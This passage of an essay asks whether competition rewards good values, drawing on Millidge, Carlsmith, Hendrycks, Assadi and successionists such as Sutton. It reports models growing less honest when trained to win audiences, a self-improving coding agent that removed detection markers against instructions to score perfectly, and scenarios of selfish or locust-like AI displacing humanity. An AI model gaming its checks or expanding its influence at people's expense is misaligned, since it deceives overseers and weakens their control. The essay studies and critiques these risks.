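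Millidge doesn't think that competition always produces cooperative values. He gives six conditions:

- The competitors have roughly equal power, so that a group can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain by cooperating.
- Cheating is possible, so they need ways to prevent it.
- They deal with each other repeatedly, remember what happened and have reputations.
- They can communicate well.
- They have limited computing power, so they follow general rules instead of working out the best action every time.

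An example shows why equal power is needed. Two villages can trade and gain 4 units each, or fight over a prize worth 10. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning and loses 6 units in the fighting either way. Fighting is then worth −1 to each on average, so both do better to trade. But if one village would win 99% of the time and lose only 1 unit in the fighting, fighting is worth 8.9 to it on average. That village has a reason to trade only if it cares about its neighbours or about something else that the fight would damage.

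The condition about computing power is more surprising. Suppose a shopkeeper can gain £10 by cheating a customer but will lose £500 in future business if she is caught. Half the time the risk of being caught is 1% and half the time it is 5%. If she can't tell which risk she faces, cheating costs her £15 on average and gains her £10, so she will do better by never cheating. If she can tell, she gains an average of £5 each time she cheats at the 1% risk. A cleverer shopkeeper might therefore be less honest, and a competition between shopkeepers would reward her for it.

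Millidge acknowledges that AIs might not meet his conditions. Some might be far more powerful than others, or clever enough to calculate exactly when to cheat. They might read each other's code so well that cheating becomes impossible, in which case they could cooperate without any of the values that help people resist temptation. They might also settle disagreements by merging their minds, which people can't do. But he points out that being stronger than any single rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together, and that weaker AIs could also form smaller coalitions.

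### Cooperation with whom?

Even if AIs did meet the conditions, people might not benefit. Cooperation is useful between those who can help or harm each other, so on this argument the strong have little reason to be kind to the weak. One reader of Millidge's talk pointed to how humans have treated other animals. We developed our cooperative values under something like his conditions, yet we keep billions of chickens in sheds. Another observed that companies can have reputations, keep agreements and form alliances, but that a world containing only companies would be dead.

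Two firms that secretly agree to keep prices high are also playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain for a while by undercutting the other, but holds back because the other would retaliate. They may treat each other with great trust and restraint, but their customers pay higher prices. So if a system has succeeded by cooperating with its equals, that is fairly good evidence of how it treats them. To learn how it treats anyone else, we would have to look at cases where it had nothing to gain from them.

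Many people care about those who can't repay them. They campaign against cruelty to animals, send money to strangers and look after relatives who will never recover. The values behind this probably spread because they helped people cooperate, but they now cover many who can't cooperate in return. This is the most hopeful evidence for Millidge's view, but it depends on people having come to care about others for their own sake, which competition may not always bring about.

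A critic in the discussion of the talk thought Millidge had overlooked this. A person may help you because he is your friend, or because helping you benefits him. In the second case, he may calculate the benefit each time or act out of habit, but the critic thought this made little difference. As a child, the critic had a habit of asking parents for lifts, which disappeared almost as soon as it stopped being useful. An AI that helped people out of habit might stop just as easily, whereas a friend would not. Another reader suggested that evolution could have led humans to cooperate through quite different social instincts, so AIs that came to cooperate by another route might have nothing we would recognise as friendship.

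Someone in the same discussion offered a more modest version of the claim, that competition can produce goodness and has done so at least once. This seems right. But one success doesn't tell us how often competition produces goodness, especially since we presumably wouldn't be here to discuss it if competition had produced nothing like us.

### Models that compete for an audience

We can now see what some contests reward by running experiments instead of waiting for evolution. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience by writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and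 Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and stories, and asked a stronger language model to flag messages that were false or harmful. After training with text feedback, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of their contests with their untrained versions. The share of messages that were flagged changed as follows:

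| What the checker looked for | Qwen before and after | Llama before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

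Nine of the ten rates rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave 80 deaths, where the news story had reported at least 78.

The paper's summary makes the effects sound larger than they are. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media. That figure is correct for Qwen, but it amounts to about 31 more false posts per thousand, and Llama's posts became more accurate. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is doubtful because El and Zou ran the checker three times, and in two of those runs it flagged exactly the same share of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. Qwen's rise in disinformation is much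 more reliable, since all three runs gave almost the same result.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personal biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The behavior that the contest rewarded therefore depended partly on who was judging it. Competition for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest.

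The experiment shows why winning such a contest is poor evidence of honesty. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they could not tell which one matched the product. Real people may do no better if they have no more information. El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to human volunteers, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. If customers could examine the watch case, or return it and warn others, an invented feature might lose sales instead. El and Zou suggest that real users could use what they already know to punish false claims.

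### A program that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines self-improvement with selection. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the new system tests its changes instead. It consists of a fixed language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The system edits this program, tests each new version on a set of coding problems and keeps every version that can still edit code. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to become parents of new ones, but every version the system keeps has some chance of being chosen.

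After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems it was tested on, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on another benchmark, Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did less well when the researchers stopped it from using its improved versions to make further changes, or when it always built on its latest version. Its improvements included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best.

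These scores probably reflected real skill. The version that the system developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot problems, twice as many as the original program, although it had never practised on them. A trick that worked only on SWE-bench would probably not have helped on Polyglot. The improved program also worked well with a different language model.

A low score was less informative. Two ancestors of the best version had scored lower than their parents, so a stricter contest that kept only the winners would have eliminated its line. To address this problem, a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates a version partly by how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the name comes from Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

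In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of stopping its language model from making up test results, which it sometimes did instead of running the tests. They scored each version with a checker that relied on certain markers in the system's records. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect the false results. The winner was therefore worse than the runner-up at what the researchers wanted. They had hidden the checking code from the system, and they found that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't hide it.

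This was a single case in a separate run, and it doesn't cast much doubt on the coding scores. But it shows how a more intense contest can make winning weaker evidence. Suppose that one entrant in a hundred has a way to cheat, and that any cheat will beat every honest entrant. The chance that a cheat wins is

1 − 0.99^n

where n is the number of entrants. With 10 entrants it is about 10%, with 100 it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99%. Adding honest competitors does raise the standard of the best honest entry, but it does nothing to stop the cheats. Someone who searches through thousands of versions for the highest score should therefore be more suspicious of the winner than someone who compares ten.

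A separate test that the entrants haven't prepared for can restore much of the evidence. If honest winners pass it 80% of the time and cheats pass it 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the winner cheated from 63% to about 18% in the contest with 100 entrants. The test would hardly help in the contest with 1,000 entrants, where almost every winner is a cheat.

Several later systems use hidden tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes one, AIDE², that modifies itself and keeps each change only after a hidden evaluation. The paper also reports scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for a more recent system on 60 SWE-bench problems. Both scores are higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50%. But the systems used different language models and didn't all face the same problems, so a higher score may come from a better language model rather than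 a better method of self-improvement.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct successor, a system that can also rewrite the part of itself that decides what to improve. It learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to design training signals for a simulated four-legged robot. On problems it had not seen, its score for predicting acceptance decisions rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a program designed by people. The zero is a little misleading because the original version failed to give its answers in the required form, so part of the improvement was only learning to use that form.

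The robot test was particularly demanding. The system practised designing signals that taught the robot to walk forward, and the researchers then asked it for signals that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Success at walking would not help much with this, since a robot can walk well without jumping. The system nearly always found signals that taught the robot to jump, whereas an earlier system that people had adapted to the task often only made the robot stand tall. This is better evidence of general skill than another good score at walking.

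A single score can leave out a lot, as one of the system's own records shows. A version that predicted conference decisions with 63% accuracy identified only 38% of the accepted papers, because it rejected about three-quarters of all the papers it judged. Another version was 61% accurate but identified 64% of the accepted papers. Conference organisers who wanted to find good papers might reasonably prefer the version with the lower score.

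Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the final test problems secret "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy", the score the system tries to raise while learning. In their main experiments, they also kept control of how the system chose parents and tested new versions. They would like future systems to be able to change both processes. That might speed up improvement, but a version could then win by making its own test easier.

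## What follows if good values lose

A contest can reward honesty or cheating, depending on its rules, and the contests of the distant future may have bad rules. Their winners may care about nothing that we value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), where he questioned the belief that evolution tends towards ever more worthwhile forms of life.

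Bostrom imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and compete for work. In one scenario, they find it cheaper to hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is far more complex than ours but has no conscious beings in it. In another, they stay conscious but do nothing except work. He suggests that jokes, dancing and art helped our ancestors show their abilities to mates and allies. If a certificate can prove ability more efficiently, people who still dance will fall behind people who don't. Either outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, only a policy coordinated across the whole world could prevent it.

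### Contests that everyone loses

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He tried to find the hardest version of the problem, which was whether good values would be at a disadvantage even if machines faithfully pursued the goals people gave them. He therefore set aside the technical problem of getting machines to do so. He also set aside whether human workers can compete with advanced machines, because he was sure that in the long run they can't. Human values might still direct machines that do all the work, much as a parent who isn't good at fighting can hire a security guard to protect the children.

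Some contests are bad for everyone in them. For example, two expeditions might race to a distant star for its raw materials. If both travel slowly, each ends up with 45 units after subtracting the fuel used. If both rush, they burn most of the materials as fuel and keep 20 each. If only one rushes, it keeps 60 and the other gets 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and both expeditions would sign an enforceable treaty to go slowly. Arms races often have the same structure. Carlsmith is optimistic that the parties can avoid many such losses by coordinating, because all of them want to. He thinks people discussing Moloch often confuse these losses with a kind that no treaty could prevent.

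### Stealing a rival's strategy

One reason for hope about the harder cases is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a mathematical proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the method herself. Both would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

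Christiano's assumption is that whatever a machine with bad goals could do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent. They could then decide later what to use their influence for. Jessica Taylor had shown what would follow. Suppose that such a machine controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If the people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the machine, then each group should on average end up with as much as the machine does, so people keep 99% of the total. (This takes for granted that influence only changes hands. A machine that could destroy the planet might get much more than 1% by threatening to do it.)

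The paperclip machine that reinvested everything for a century used this kind of strategy, and a person who wants a happy world could do the same. One critic objected that people may be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an obedient machine might copy its owner's mistakes. Christiano answered that the owner could ask the machine to acquire influence that she can use later. This would help if she knows enough to ask for it, but he worries that many people won't.

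### Locusts

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a rival with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants to build something with a galaxy, even paperclips, has to save some of it, while the locusts can burn it all to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. A treaty to go slowly would have appealed to both expeditions in the race to the star, but it wouldn't appeal to locusts because it offers them nothing they want.

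Even a small speed advantage could matter over such distances. If colonists leave Earth at 90% of the speed of light, and locusts leave at the same time and travel 1% faster, the locusts will reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 11 million years earlier.

A reader of the talk replied that defence will probably be easier than attack in space, because resources are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever arrives first could protect them easily. The reader put the chance of this at about 80%, and therefore estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Others pointed out that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, or that someone might find a way to destroy whole regions of space without conquering them.

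Easy defence also protects locusts if they arrive first. If locusts and colonists start at opposite ends of a line of galaxies and each keeps what it reaches, a 1% advantage in speed gives the locusts only 50.25% of the line. But if both start from Earth, the locusts reach every distant galaxy first. The reader's 20% therefore seems too low for locusts that come from our civilisation, unless we stop them early or get a long head start.

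Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the opponent from all possible value systems, since almost any values will be at a disadvantage against some rival. Whether the real future will contain that rival is a separate question. But he also lists several more ordinary ways in which good agents could be at a disadvantage:

- They may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which they would count as a cost.
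- They may have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies.
- They may spend resources making sure that their descendants share their values, while their rivals don't care what their own descendants want.
- Their values may be harder to persuade others to accept.
- They may stop to think while less cautious rivals go ahead.

Many of these would also handicap a bad agent that had scruples or something fragile to protect. Refusing to lie may be an advantage where agents meet repeatedly as rough equals, as Millidge's conditions require. But Carlsmith doubts that we can rely on such examples. Liberal societies have competed well for roughly a century, which is little evidence about every political strategy that might be tried.

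### What a locust world might contain

A world that locusts had won might still have some value. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so Carlsmith expects at least the most dangerous ones to be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also contain knowledge, and a changing variety of creatures instead of endless copies of one thing. He is less hopeful about pleasure, or about kindness to the weak, which cooperation among equals doesn't require. He also questions the idea that whatever works well is beautiful, giving missiles as an example of something that works well but isn't very beautiful.

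What follows depends on how closely the good things are tied to success. Suppose two kinds of mind, one conscious and one not, start with equal numbers, and consciousness lowers growth from 5% a round to 4.95%. After 10,000 rounds, fewer than 1% of minds would be conscious. If consciousness instead raised growth by the same amount, nearly all of them would be. We don't know which is closer to the truth, or whether a mind could be intelligent without being conscious. Carlsmith finds it plausible that unrestrained competition would be very bad, and thinks that is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

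### Assadi's three conditions

Competition may already have produced a future that nobody chose. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farming may have replaced hunting and gathering. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases, and most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have decided together.

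Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out to be good, because the definition is about how it comes about. Three conditions could each prevent it:

- a world government that can forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage
- strong coordination among many states or groups
- a defensive advantage so great that a community can ignore its competitors

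Small groups have coordinated without a government. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, moved along by one each day and enforced the rules themselves. Coordinating with a rival that is trying to deceive you is harder. Assadi discusses the idea that two powers might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties. But in a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear weapons that would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine weapon.

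Isolation can be a defence. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life while farmers took over the mainland, because nobody could easily reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. But a community would first have to survive a very long period of competition.

If a future shaped by competition is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

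P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of the three steps has a probability of 50%, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Assadi concludes that only someone very confident could dismiss the possibility. That is slightly too strong, since anyone who is 80% confident that each step won't happen gets a result below 1%. But the three steps may have common causes. Countries too suspicious of each other to form a world government may also be too suspicious to keep treaties, so 80% confidence against the second step would be harder to justify.

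Rich countries keep up many practices that don't help them compete, which may suggest that people already choose their future, but Assadi warns that this freedom may be temporary. If growth reaches a limit and population keeps rising, people may again have little to spare. Once technology stops changing so quickly, selection will have time to favor the practices that work best with it. Hanson thinks competition between cultures is too weak at present, but it could still become very strong later.

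### Selfish machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects a version of this future much sooner. The argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: AI systems will vary, later systems will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread more than others.

Premise 2: Competition between companies and between states will weaken human control over which kinds spread.

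Premise 3: Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

Conclusion: The most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks compares an AI system told never to break the law with another told not to get caught. Suppose both could take an illegal shortcut worth £1,000, with a 1% chance of a £50,000 fine. The first has to refuse, while the second takes the shortcut and gains £500 on average. A company that wants to beat its rivals may prefer the second. Programs can also be copied and altered in minutes, so selection could work much faster on them than on animals. Hendrycks expects less scrupulous systems to outcompete any unselfish ones that developers build. But if the fine were £200,000, the shortcut would lose £1,000 on average, so which system does better depends partly on the law.

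*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" broadly for traits that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. A navigation app that leaves its users unable to read a map might qualify, although it has no desires. Hendrycks also concludes that selfish systems will have no motivation to cooperate with people. This claim about motives needs more support than evidence that such systems spread.

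In "The Selfish Machine?", the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich question the third premise. They argue that selection by intelligent breeders who look ahead resembles natural selection much less than Hendrycks supposes. People have bred dogs for docility and obedience, and might do the same with AI systems. Even fierce competition wouldn't have to favour selfishness if customers wanted obedient products. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

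Their comparison with domestication shows that selection doesn't have to make machines selfish, but it is only partly reassuring. People have also bred dogs to fight, and some of those dogs bit people who had no say in the breeding. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, but training the models to win customers still slightly increased misrepresentation. Domestication protects the public only if the breeders want what is good for the public and keep control of the breeding, and competition could undermine both conditions. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is certain either, and recommends designing the motives of AI systems carefully, limiting what they may do and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

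### Restraining the contest

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values. People might have to forbid creating minds with such values, or limit reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

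A government that could enforce such rules everywhere could also enforce much worse ones. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no freer neighbours to envy, and it could stagnate without falling behind other states. It would not necessarily end competition, since its departments and officials would still compete for influence.

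Assadi measures what an effort can achieve by how much it lowers the probability of the bad outcome. If a campaign for world government lowered the chance that competition would ruin the future from 40% to 39%, but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two percentage points, it would be a mistake unless tyranny were less than half as bad as a future ruined by competition. Assadi also points out that people who think competition has determined most of history should doubt their ability to change its course.

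These objections are strongest against a plan to control everything. Countries agreed to stop producing the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without giving up trade or elections, and Assadi suggests that promoting this kind of coordination may be better than promoting world government. A ban on creating locust-like minds might be similarly narrow. But it would be harder to enforce, because a few refrigerators that use banned chemicals do little harm, while one successful launch of such minds might be enough to lose a large part of the universe. We would also need a way to recognise such a mind before it spread.

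### Losing without approving

Someone who decides that restraining competition would fail, or would do more harm than good, can accept that good values will probably lose and still think that would be terrible. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it. That means no one is to blame, but it doesn't make the early farmers' poor health any less bad.

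If someone expects good values to lose, regretting it can affect what she does. A librarian who can't save her city from an invading army can still hide the books. Similarly, someone who expects machines to replace us might try to influence which machines do it, because more than one kind might be able to win. She might also think it worthwhile to make the years before then good. If she were neutral about the outcome, she would have much less reason to do any of this.

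### Welcoming the successor

Other people think we should be glad to be replaced. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which machines learn from rewards), said in a 2023 talk that we "should not resist succession" by AI, but embrace it and prepare for it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable:

1. No organisation gives humanity a single, agreed view of how to run the world.
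2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop when machines are as intelligent as people.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI systems or to people enhanced by AI. In his first step, he argues in effect that two of Assadi's conditions don't hold now, which doesn't show that they never will. His fourth step is close to Land's prediction about intelligence and has similar weaknesses.

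These four steps don't imply that succession would be good, and Sutton argues for that separately. He thinks we should be proud of understanding intelligence and of starting a great new stage in the universe, in which designed beings follow beings that merely reproduce. He has also asked why we would want to keep greater beings subservient. So he relies on winning to predict succession, but mostly uses other standards to argue that we should welcome it. Those standards need more defence than he gives them. Nuclear weapons also began a new stage in history, and few people are glad of them for that reason. Sutton suggests that we could think of the machines as our offspring, but Hume's sapling was also the offspring of the tree it destroyed, and parents are usually proud of children who treat others well.

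He also says he wants the change to be voluntary. That is a humane condition, but it doesn't fit well with inevitability, because people who would refuse succession have no real choice if it will happen anyway.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, states his standard more explicitly. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He stresses that it should be conscious and able to keep developing itself and discovering new kinds of value. An unconscious machine that defeated everyone would fail his test, which is why he wants people to be careful about what they build.

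Faggella doesn't think winning is enough, but his second requirement could let in unpleasant winners, since locusts also go on developing themselves. If they were conscious too, only the demand for moral value could exclude them, and we would still have to decide what that means. Being more valuable also doesn't by itself entitle a successor to take over. A family might get far more happiness from your house than you do, but that wouldn't give them the right to throw you out. A successor might be worthy in Faggella's sense and still owe something to the people who were here before it.

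### Why such views might spread

In "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit criticises these ideas by asking why they might become popular, rather than whether they are true. People who build or depend on AI may find it painful to believe that it could end humanity. They can ease that discomfort by deciding that the end of humanity would be desirable, heroic or at any rate inevitable. Kulveit expects cultural evolution to produce and spread versions of the idea that do this well, for example by making human beings seem less valuable or by describing machines as our rightful heirs.

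Sober's distinction also applies to beliefs. If a belief spreads because it comforts people, it was selected for comfort, and its popularity is no evidence that it is true. The belief may still be true, and the fear of being replaced may also spread for reasons that have little to do with evidence. But Kulveit's explanation gives people a reason to check their arguments more carefully when the conclusion would let them keep a well-paid job with a clear conscience.

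### From "it can't be stopped" to "it should be welcomed"

The argument from inevitability is easiest to assess if we separate what it supports from what it doesn't:

Premise 1: Nobody can prevent machines from replacing humanity.

Premise 2: Nobody has a duty to do what is impossible.

Conclusion: Nobody has a duty to prevent machines from replacing humanity.

This argument is valid, and the second premise is widely accepted. If the first premise is true, we shouldn't blame people for failing to stop the machines. But it doesn't follow that we should welcome the outcome. A doctor has no duty to cure an incurable disease, but the patient's death is still bad. The argument would need a further premise that whatever is inevitable is good. That premise is a form of moral futurism, and it implies that every incurable disease is good.

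If good values are going to lose, that is much more a reason to prepare for the loss than to embrace it. People who live below a failing dam should move to higher ground, but they don't have to think the flood will be a good thing. Some people may find it easier to live with a loss if they stop resenting it, and that can be wise. But a widow can make peace with her husband's death and still think he should have lived.

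The first premise may also be true only in the sense that machines will replace us eventually. People may still affect when that happens, what the machines are like and how they treat anyone who remains. Delaying the replacement could be as worthwhile as delaying the return of slavery, and would give people more time to learn whether the machines were conscious.

Believing predictions of this kind can also help make them true. Suppose ten companies are trying to build a dangerous machine, and each would stop if the other nine did but believes they never will. All ten will carry on, and each can truthfully say that it couldn't have prevented the outcome alone, even though they could have prevented it together. Each company should find out whether the other nine would sign an agreement before it tells the public that the machine is inevitable.
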